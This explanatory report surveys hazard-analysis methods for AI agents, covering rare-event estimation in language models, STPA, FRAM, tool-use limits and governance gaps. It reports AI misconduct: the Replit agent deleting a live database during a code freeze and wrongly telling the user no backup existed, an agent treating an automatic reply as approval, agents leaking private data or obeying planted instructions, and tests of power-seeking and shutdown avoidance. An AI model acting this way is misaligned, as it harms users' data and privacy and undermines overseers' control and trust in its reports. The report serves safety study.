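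Shared causes have defeated real safeguards. Leveson cites the Macondo oil-well accident, where design and maintenance problems defeated the redundancy in the device meant to seal the well. For chains that depend on each other, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. The wrong line number would be one such event, with arrows to both the agent and the lock, but the diagram helps only if somebody has thought to include that event.

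### How much a clean test can support

A real company would have to estimate the agent's violation rate from tests. If the agent breaks its rule with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, that probability is 5% when:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

An agent that broke its rule more often than about 1 time in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without a violation less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this rate of 1 in 1,000 a 95% upper bound. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials.

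The bound applies to each decision, so at 20 decisions a job, 3,000 clean trials are still consistent with an agent that endangers the crew in 2% of jobs. The evidence is weaker for rare situations. In the company's earlier tests, only three simulated jobs included a message that contradicted the record. Even if the agent behaved well in all three, the upper bound on its failure rate in such jobs is 63%.

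The bound also holds only if the trials resemble actual use. A company that runs the same job 3,000 times learns very little about other jobs.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Researchers have recently looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour without millions of trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five models and used another model to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each and always chose the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, choosing words with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share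 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To get estimates from fewer answers, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The original model gives answer xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ) and the altered one with probability q(xᵢ). If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of a harmful answer. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

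Angell and colleagues then had a model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Some of the lowest estimates are too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary answers, but ordinary sampling quickly produced harmful answers to the riskiest rewordings. Passing a test with one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer other wordings safely.

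The experiments covered single questions and answers, not agents that take many steps, and the judge can make mistakes. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of even rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained an altered copy of the model to produce a chosen rare event more often, then applied the same kind of correction. They tested the method on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted. On the smaller model, 128 samples per estimate were typically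 enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs. That is impressive for so few samples, but an error of that size could change whether a risk is judged acceptable.

Other researchers are trying to avoid using the altered copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a method that searches the model's internal activity. The paper calls this method "diagnostic rather than defensive" because it measures a danger without reducing it.

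Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed. Their method could estimate how often the switching agent energises the line after reading one particular message, but not how often crews send such messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) vary the prompt. They estimate the probability of bad behaviour for each test prompt, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate from them to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

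They also tested for misaligned actions by generating 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asking it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test prompt had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently with real tools than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

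To get from individual prompts to a whole deployment, Jones and colleagues use the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 20 equal probabilities of 0.001, this is the same as the switching calculation. The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use, so they account for a larger number of prompts but not for different kinds of prompts.

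### The dispute over quantification

Estimating how often a model gives a certain answer is much easier than estimating how often it will contribute to a catastrophe. Wisakanto and colleagues think assessors should try to estimate both, and have adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to do so. The assessor lists an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, then traces pathways between these and harm, working both forward and backward. The assessor gives each risk a likelihood and a severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

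Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the usual engineering method of calculating probabilities does not work for AI. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. For steps that involve society, the assessor will usually have to rely on structured expert judgement, but the researchers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

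Probability bands widen quickly along a chain. If each of four steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. An assessor can use such a range to distinguish risks with very different probabilities, but seldom to show that a risk is low enough to accept. The case for the procedure is strongest when a developer has to compare many different risks and would otherwise rely on unwritten guesses.

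Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, also strongly recommend collecting expert forecasts in a structured way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that does at least as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks.) But they suspect that fault trees and event trees alone are too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve political and economic interactions as well as component failures.

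Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that quantification breaks down entirely for loss of control. They study AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. Control is lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They give three reasons why nobody can calculate the probability:

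1. There is no established way to divide the path to loss of control into steps.
2. No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there are no past cases to count.
3. Tests of a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, are too immature to supply the figures.

They contrast this with criminals' use of AI for cyberattacks, where analysts can assign probabilities to a chain because they have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data about attackers.

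The second reason is the weakest. PRA is meant to estimate the probability of events that have rarely or never happened by combining steps that have happened. An absence of catastrophes would matter less if analysts had good data on each step. They now have some cases of possible early steps, such as the 10 runs out of 122 in which test agents acted against outsiders, but no rate for ordinary use and no agreement on which steps would come next. The first and third reasons are therefore convincing for an agent with broad access to its developer's systems. They are much less convincing for the switching agent, which has two commands and makes the same kind of decision thousands of times under the same rule. A company can count how often that agent breaks the rule, as long as it restarts the count when the supplier changes the model.

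Leveson's objection is more basic. She defines risk by how well the controls can keep a system within its safety constraints, not by probability and severity. Software also has no natural failure rate, unlike a valve that wears out. A probability can also make a false belief look like a measurement. An analyst who shared the belief at Moerdijk that the catalyst was harmless would probably have given a runaway reaction a probability of zero. Yet similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants, where special conditions had prevented an explosion.

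This view is most persuasive while a system is still being designed, or when it is updated faster than anyone can collect data on it. Even without knowing the agent's error rate, a designer can see that only a written instruction stops it from energising an occupied line. But the power of a control has no unit of measurement. A company that can afford a better lock or a second supervisor, but not both, still needs some idea of how often each would fail.

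## Turning traced chains into design constraints

A chain leads to a hazard only if every step in it happens, so designers can break it by preventing any one step. A design constraint is a requirement that prevents a step, such as "the switch must not close while anyone is on the line". The electricity company could meet this requirement with a padlock or with a sentence in the agent's instructions, but the sentence works only if the agent obeys it.

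### Five kinds of measure

The table starts with the measures that assume least about how the agent behaves.

| Measure | In the switching example | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | a machine controlled from the ground repairs the line | nobody climbs up when the machine gets stuck |
| Make a step physically impossible | a padlock holds the switch open | the lock is on the right switch, and nobody takes it off early |
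| Limit what the agent can reach | the agent's account can isolate lines but not energise them | the agent has no other route, such as a second account or a helpful employee |
| Require confirmation | the switch waits until a person approves "energise" | that person knows where the crew is and checks every time |
| Instruct the agent | the written rule about the record | the agent follows the rule in every situation, including untested ones |

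*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) also puts eliminating the causes of a hazard first and controlling them second. But a measure that ranks higher in this order may work less well in practice. For example, a padlock whose spare key hangs next to the switch may protect the crew less than a careful supervisor does.

A measure's place in the table also depends on what enforces it. The agent cannot skip a confirmation step if the switch itself waits for approval, but if the agent has only been told to ask first, the confirmation counts as another instruction. In the simulated attacks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission, then sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval. Even an enforced confirmation loses much of its value once approval becomes routine.

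Instructions are still worth giving because they take almost no effort to give, and an agent that usually follows them will seldom test the stronger safeguards.

### Two repairs of the switching example

One repair is the gate mentioned earlier, which updates the record as the crew passes through. Entering the line and changing the record to "on" become a single event. If the agent obeys its rule, the backward search is now short:

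| Round | States added | Event that leads toward the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (live, on, off) and (live, on, on) | these are the hazard |
| 1 | (dead, on, off) | energise |
| 2 | none | the search ends |

With the gate, no event leads into (dead, on, off) from outside the set, so the search ends without reaching the initial state, which means the hazard is unreachable. As before, this result fails if the agent ignores the record.

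The gate therefore leaves these assumptions:

- The agent never energises the line while the record reads "on", and it reads the current record, not an old copy.
- The crew never enters a live line.
- Nobody gets onto the line except through the gate, and the record stays "on" until the last person has left.
- Nothing else changes the record, such as a restart of the agent's computer.
- The line is dead whenever the switch is open, so no household generator is feeding it.

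The other repair is a padlock that belongs to the crew. The crew locks the switch open before anyone enters, keeps the key, and removes the lock after the last person has left. The hazard can arise only if the agent energises an occupied line, which the padlock prevents, or if the crew enters a live one, which the crew's rule forbids. The search therefore adds no states, regardless of the record and even if the agent may send any command at any time.

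The padlock leaves these assumptions:

- The crew never enters a live line.
- The lock goes on before anyone enters and comes off only after everyone has left.
- It is on the switch for the line where the crew is working.
- It holds, and nobody cuts it off or uses a spare key.
- Again, the line has no other source of current.

The fault tree from earlier shows the difference compactly. Its top event was:

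T = L + C · R · N + C · R · X

L means that the crew steps onto a live line, C that the crew is on a line that was dead when they entered it, R that the agent restores the current, N that a report is missing, and X that the agent disregards a record that reads "on". The gate rules out N, which leaves T = L + C · R · X. The padlock prevents R while C is true, which leaves T = L.

Neither repair removes L, because a crew that goes up a live line is in danger whatever the agent does, and a single event from the initial state can put them there. But the padlock can make the crew's rule easier to follow, because a padlock on the switch, unlike the current, is easy to see. If the padlock fits only on an open switch, and the crew enters only after locking it, a jammed switch and a false "isolated" message no longer put anyone on a live line.

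### Limits on data and tools

An agent that handles emails and files has no switch to lock. The nearest equivalent is a separate program that checks each of the agent's commands and can refuse to carry it out. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose a way to work out what such a program should refuse. (An LLM is a large language model.)

Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in an office worker's calendar. It can list events, change them and send emails. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues about the change. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked as designed.

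Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find requirements that would prevent this. They list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a delay is a loss. They then ask what behaviour could lead to each loss and decide which losses matter enough to address. This gives two requirements:

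1. Emails about a change must contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user has authorised it.
2. The agent must promptly tell everyone else attending an event when it changes.

This is a shortened form of STPA. It omits the control structure and the table of unsafe control actions, so an analyst who followed it could miss timing problems, such as a notice that goes out before the change is final.

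A program cannot check a phrase like "nothing private" until somebody defines it. Doshi and colleagues turn the privacy requirement into a limit on where data may go. An event's details are private to its attendees, anything derived from private data is also private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. They turn the notice requirement into a limit on the order of actions: one email to each attendee must directly follow every change.

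In general, the checking program always blocks some actions, requires others, permits others without asking, and asks the user to confirm only those that are unclear or high-stakes. It can also block combinations of actions that would each be harmless alone. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them. An agent may need to read private files and to publish, but it should not publish what it has just read from those files.

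To apply such limits, the program needs information about which data is private, which sources are trustworthy, and whether a tool only reads data or can also change it or send it elsewhere. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, to require every tool to supply this information as labels. The program could then block private data from an outgoing email without analyzing the email's wording. But if a label is wrong, such as when a calendar tool marks a medical appointment as public, the program will let that private data through. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to be able to trust the labels on their own tools, but not the labels on tools from an open market.

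Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model, using a program called Alloy that examines every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the limits but none once they were added, and the modelled agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify people. This guarantee applies only to the model, and they have yet to build the program that would enforce the limits on a working agent. Nor have they measured how many risky interactions it would catch with real tools, how much useful work it would prevent, or whether users would tire of its requests. They recommend the approach for agents with one narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that may do almost anything.

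### The Replit database deletion

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025, he had been using Replit to build an app for nine days when the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr's own account, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, although the data was real.

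The earlier example of an office's records defined the hazard as "records gone with no usable copy". Here a copy existed, but Lemkin nearly did not use it. Traced backward, the chain looks like this:

1. The live records are gone, and Lemkin believes that nobody can restore them.
2. He believes this because the agent told him so. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.
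3. The records are gone because the agent ran destructive commands on the database.
4. The commands reached live data because development and the live app shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised.
5. The agent could run them during a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change, because the freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

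Lemkin then recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reports.

SaaStr is guessing at the agent's reasons when it writes that the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. It is also unclear whether the agent invented its answer about the backup or did not know. The designers did not need to settle either point. If development has its own database, a destructive command issued there cannot reach the live records, whether the agent is confused or following an attacker's instructions.

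Replit chose this repair. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV, and announced that the company had begun to separate the databases automatically. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The agent also gained access to the documentation on backups, which makes a false answer less likely, but a user who can restore a project with one click does not have to rely on the agent's answer.

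Replit's documentation page *Development and production* states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database to the production database. If the agent has renamed a column, Replit asks the user to confirm that this is a rename, and drops the data in the column if the user does not. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. Stopping this chain therefore depends on the user reading the question properly, which is a weaker safeguard than separating the agent from the production database.

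The restriction also applies to the production database that Replit manages. Some apps use another database through a connection the user added, and an analyst would have to check separately whether the agent can write to it.

### What safeguards cost

Every constraint rules out some useful actions along with the dangerous ones. A crew that drives home with the key to its padlock leaves the line dead, even if the line supplies a hospital whose generator has failed. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in exchange for stronger guarantees, but one limit they mention is too strict for their own example. It blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash, so it could never send the required notices. A milder limit hides unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

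A design constraint can also cause trouble for people who never had the original problem. Under Replit's older system, anyone who copied an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. Its documentation includes advice for users whose published apps then stopped working or lost access to their data.

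Safeguards can create new hazards too. The collision-warning device TCAS could distract pilots by telling them to climb or descend during take-off. Its designers added a setting that shows nearby aircraft but gives no instructions. A pilot who leaves it on for the rest of the flight will get no instructions when another aircraft comes too close. According to Leveson, the designers assumed that pilots would use the setting only during take-off and on final approach to parallel runways, which gave airlines another assumption to check.

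Something similar may have happened while Replit was separating its databases. In *Development Database?*, a thread on a Replit user forum, a user reports that the database pane suddenly read "Development Database", although it held live data and no other database was listed. The label appeared before the databases were separated, so someone who trusted it might have let the agent experiment on real users' data.

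People are tempted to bypass a safeguard that slows them down. After losing the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA set up an independent authority to approve engineering decisions. Leveson examined this authority, and one risk was that approvals would take so long that engineers would stop asking for them. An analyst should therefore repeat the backward trace after adding a safeguard, and include new events such as "the crew loses the key" or "an engineer cuts off the lock".

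### Watching for assumptions that expire

Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. One requirement for TCAS assumed there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers expected traffic to reach that level by 1990 and not to exceed it for the next 20 years, so the assumption had an expiry date. Most assumptions about an AI agent have no such date, and they can become false when the supplier replaces the model, a colleague connects a new tool, or a new crew picks up habits from someone who takes short cuts.

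Leveson's remedy is the assumption-based leading indicator, a warning sign that an assumption that safety depends on has failed or become dangerously weak. For each indicator, the company writes down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. It also makes somebody responsible for the check. It should plan the response in advance, because people tend to explain away bad news. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the accident reported most of the practices that led to it, and nobody corrected them.

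For the switching example with the gate and the padlock, the list might include:

| Assumption | How to check it | When | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not energise while the record reads "on". | repeat the simulated jobs, with more contradictory messages | before using a new version of the model | people restore the current instead |
| The agent can only isolate and energise lines. | list its tools, accounts and permissions | whenever someone adds a tool, and every month | remove the access and repeat the trace |
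| The crew locks the switch before entering. | visit repair sites unannounced | every month, and after staff changes | stop the work and find out why |

The padlock makes the agent's rule less urgent to check, but a company that stopped checking it would be relying on the lock alone.

Leveson distinguishes shaping actions, which keep an assumption true, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Using a padlock that fits only on an open switch is a shaping action. Connecting the dead line to earth with a cable is a hedging action, because it helps protect the crew if somebody restores the current anyway. A signpost is a foreseeable change, such as a new version of the model, that triggers a response planned in advance. The electricity company can respond only if it hears about the change, so it would need its supplier to announce every update.

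Leveson decides which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail. This avoids invented probabilities. But almost any assumption about a trained model's behaviour could plausibly fail, so the test rules out few of them. The company would still have to rank the rest, and Leveson suggests ranking them by the severity of the hazards that depend on them.

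A long list of indicators does not in itself prevent accidents. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the shuttle programme just before the loss of *Columbia*, and Leveson says none of them helped to predict it. An indicator tied to a particular assumption can be much simpler. For the approval authority, Leveson proposes tracking how long approvals take, since a rise would give managers time to act before engineers began to avoid the process. A company whose supervisor approves an agent's requests could also watch for falling approval times. If the supervisor used to take two minutes over each request and now takes ten seconds, the checks have probably become routine.

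The evidence for the approach is still thin. Leveson points to the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, where safety depended on having two air traffic controllers on duty and on airlines training pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted a controller. Both assumptions had been false for some time, and apparently nobody was checking the training. But the relevant assumptions are easier to identify after an accident than before one. Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a working drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff already used. The plant adopted 14 of the signs, so its staff evidently found them useful, but the trial did not test whether they would give warning of an accident. Leveson describes her own experience of recording the assumptions behind TCAS as anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluations.

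## What comparisons and trials of the methods have found

A company choosing between these methods would want to know whether one finds more hazards than another, whether different analysts using the same method find the same hazards, and whether using a method prevents losses. Each question requires a different kind of study.

To compare how much two methods find, researchers can give two qualified teams the same system and documents and have each team use a different method. They need to check the results against flaws that they planted in the system or that came to light later. They also need to count missed flaws, false alarms and hours of work, not just hazards, because a team can lengthen its list by splitting one hazard into five or by adding things that could never happen.

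To measure agreement, several analysts must apply the same method to the same material without talking to each other. Suppose one analyst of the switching example lists four ways for the crew to end up on a live line, another lists five, and three appear on both lists. Together they have found six ways and agree on half of them. Even perfect agreement would not mean the lists were complete, because both analysts could forget the household generator.

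Prevention is the hardest to study because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a chemical plant has a major accident once in 100 years on average, and a method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 4,700 years of plant operation with the method and as many without it. With 100 plants in each group, the study would last about 47 years. Counting hazardous states instead of accidents would give an answer sooner, if the plants notice and report those states.

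### STPA and HAZOP at a fertiliser plant

Leveson, who developed STPA, knows of very few scientific comparisons between it and HAZOP, the method that uses guidewords such as "late" and "more". In the published ones, the HAZOP team is usually expert while the STPA team is often inexperienced, and the systems analyzed are often very simple. Both flaws probably make STPA look worse than it is, although Leveson is not a neutral judge of her own method.

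Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most useful. It concerns a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which has both automatic and human controls. A HAZOP team analysed the system before the plant opened. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not require a seal gas supply valve to close whenever the methanator, a reactor that removes the last carbon oxides from the gas, shut down automatically. An STPA team then analysed the same system without being told about the fire.

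| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Team | many specialists who knew the design in detail | less than half as many people, less familiar with the system |
| Time allowed | the full study | less than half as long |
| Information | from before the plant opened | from before the plant opened |
| Cause of the fire | missed | found |

Both teams included experts with more than ten years' experience of their method. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions, and independent reviewers checked its work for gaps. Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team produced, so it is unclear how many the plant's engineers would have had to read to find the important one.

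Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. According to Jamal and colleagues, the HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing logic in the automatic controls, missing feedback, conflicting commands from two controllers, or an automatic shutdown that works in every case except one. This fits HAZOP's weakness at finding flaws in the intended design.

The result is impressive for a smaller team with less time, but it comes from one plant. The researchers used that plant after its HAZOP had already missed something, so the comparison could not have favored HAZOP. If some of the HAZOP's 436 actions prevented other accidents, the researchers could not credit it for them, because those accidents never happened. A fairer test would select plants before anyone knew how their HAZOP studies had turned out. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also appears to be one of the researchers.

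The preference for STPA over fault trees in work on AI rests more on argument than on tests. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, event trees and HAZOP for their own study without trying them. Their objection that fault trees trace outcomes to the failure of individual parts is overstated, because a fault tree can include a part that works properly at the wrong time. Their better objection is that fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a company that gradually loses control of its AI agents may never experience.

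### Early trials on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked a more basic question, whether analysts can use STPA on AI systems at all. They chose three systems that differ in how they learn and in how people use them:

| System | Where the information came from |
|---|---|
| a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies | a meeting with its developers and a published paper |
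| a learning program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes | monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| models that turn text into images, used to plan videos | eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

The lead author analysed all three and drew nine control diagrams. The steps of STPA still applied, but some needed adapting. Rismani and colleagues published the adapted version as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

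One change is that the analyses include losses of privacy, creativity and diversity as well as death and injury. PHASE also tells analysts to let a component change roles between contexts. A doctor who is allowed to ignore a hospital's sepsis alarm is the controller, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alarm, the same program in effect controls the doctor. Finally, PHASE adds loss scenarios in which developers retrain a model, or people find new uses for it, faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

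The same person applied STPA, developed the PHASE guideline from that experience and carried out most of the evaluation. The co-authors reviewed the work and experts checked the hazards, but no second analyst repeated it independently. The trial is good evidence that one analyst can complete the steps for three very different systems, but weak evidence that PHASE finds more hazards than an ordinary discussion would. Eight months of meetings with the developers of an insulin program would probably produce a list of hazards under any method.

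In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius analysed an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it and might send confidential code to outsiders. Mylius worked alone from a published outline of a safety case. He traced one of six losses, the loss of intellectual property, through one of 18 hazards and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but nobody analysed the same agent with an unstructured method to test this.

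Mylius also proposes a trial in which an AI company would have one or two people apply STPA to a danger it already worries about, compare their results with the hazards its current methods had found, and record the cost. But almost any second look at a system turns up something new, so the company would also need a control group that spent the same number of hours on a second round of its usual method.

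### A coding agent inside its developer

The most detailed of these trials is the study by Carlucci and colleagues, cited earlier, in the discussion of probabilities, for its doubts about numbers. They used public documents to construct a typical AI developer, gave it an agent that writes code for the company, and applied three methods to the result. The findings therefore concern a composite company.

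They list six losses:

1. intellectual property
2. adherence to the company's ethical standards or safety policies
3. reputation
4. revenue or shareholder value
5. compliance with the law
6. human control over the company's infrastructure or code

All six are losses to the developer. Carlucci and colleagues chose this to keep the system boundary clear, and they treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level. An analyst working for the public would probably start with deaths and damage outside the company, and might then find hazards that are missing here.

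The eight hazards, slightly simplified, are:

1. The agent has permissions that its task does not require.
2. The company uses the agent's output without an effective independent check.
3. Critical information reaches people only after automated systems have filtered it.
4. The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy.
5. The agent is working on a problem beyond those it has been validated for.
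6. The agent acts faster than the company can detect and stop a problem.
7. The system under evaluation has influenced the criteria, tools or data used to evaluate it.
8. The company has come to depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

None of these depends on the agent's motives, so the company can act on the list without first settling what its model "wants".

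### Gaps in published governance

Carlucci and colleagues examined governance using Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a written plan. AI developers do not publish such a plan, so they compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. The researchers then checked whether every control action in it had a controller, feedback and a clear responsibility.

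They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe technical safeguards in some detail but say much less about who sets the policies behind them. For example, they describe limits on which commands an agent may run but not who writes and updates those limits. They also do not name anyone to maintain the access policy, assess catastrophic risks and summarise them every quarter, pause or restrict a model, or report incidents. California law already requires the risk assessments and summaries.

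One gap in the documents is that they name no one with the authority to reduce deployment, though they identify a senior safety executive who can expand it by letting staff use a model temporarily before a full audit. They mention an ability to pause or restrict models, but if no one is assigned to use it, it may go unused when a decision is urgent and unpopular.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may well have people in these positions and not publish the fact. The gaps are therefore evidence about what outsiders can verify. A regulator could easily close many of them by asking each developer for a name or a job title.

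### What FRAM added

The STPA part of the study found ways in which the company's controls could fail as designed. For instance, the safety team might shut the agent down only after it has produced something harmful, because the decision needed too many approvals. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM, the method that follows ordinary variations through connected functions, to ask how controls that work at first could get worse. They modelled six functions, such as writing code with the agent and setting policies, and describe four patterns:

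- **Controls drift together.** The company's policies shape the work of its developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring staff. Pressure to work faster can loosen all of these at once, so the safeguards stop being independent.
- **The model changes overnight.** The company installs a new model, but its safeguards still fit the old one.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** As the agent writes more of the code and tests, people increasingly judge its new work against its old work, including any habitual mistakes.
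- **The explanation steers the review.** A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may check whether the two agree instead of judging the code independently.

The second pattern is a sudden step, which an ordinary event chain could also include. The other three would be hard to describe as a sequence of events, so they better justify adding FRAM. The researchers also discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

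FRAM is meant for people who can watch how work is actually done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how it is supposed to be done. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades controls. It normally assumes that technology's performance varies little, too, and they had to drop that assumption for an AI agent.

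One study ran STECA, STPA and FRAM in parallel but recommends using them one after another, in that order. Nobody gave the same documents to experienced engineers working without these methods, so it is unknown how many of the findings required them.

### Whether another analyst would agree

Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make an analyst's judgements visible but still depend on them. This variation is acceptable if a company treats the results as a list of things to investigate. But the total of about 50 gaps is a poor measure of how incomplete the published governance is, because another team could divide the same gaps into 30 or 80.

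The losses listed by Carlucci and colleagues can be roughly compared with Mylius's, since both studies concern an AI agent inside its developer and each lists six losses. Both lists include intellectual property, reputation, money and legal compliance. Mylius adds research productivity and the company's capacity to operate, while Carlucci and colleagues add internal standards and human control over infrastructure. The lists therefore share four of eight losses, or five of seven if capacity to operate and control over infrastructure are counted as the same loss.

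The hazard lists differ more, with 18 hazards on one and eight on the other. Mylius's first hazard is an action, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, whereas most hazards in the later study describe the state of the company. The comparison isn't a proper test of agreement, because the studies have different aims and Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius. Still, it illustrates how much the result depends on choices made before the systematic part of the method begins.

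### A forecast for an AI-run road system

In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) analysed a hypothetical system in which a highly capable AI called MILTON manages an Australian state's roads around 2050. MILTON controls driverless cars, signs and other equipment, and deals with drivers, police and the media.

One study used the EAST Broken Links method. The analyst draws networks of the tasks, of the people and machines involved, and of the information that passes between them. The analyst then breaks each link in turn and asks what could happen if the information did not arrive. For example, if the AI system MILTON never receives data about crashes, it cannot learn what is causing them.

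The networks contained five main tasks, 33 participants and 41 kinds of information. Breaking the links produced 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between participants. The table shows some of the risk categories, and a risk can count in more than one.

| What the risk affects | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| safety | 183 |
| efficiency | 132 |
| public relations | 73 |
| human control over MILTON | 21 |
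| the environment | 21 |
| the economy | 18 |

The 73 risks to public relations are a useful result because an analyst looking only for causes of crashes would have missed most of them. The total of 363 is less informative because it depends on how finely the team divided the tasks and information, and because nobody can check a forecast against a system that has not been built.

One analyst broke the links, a second reviewed the results, and they settled disagreements by discussion. This probably improved the list, but two analysts working separately would have better shown how consistently the method leads different people to the same risks.

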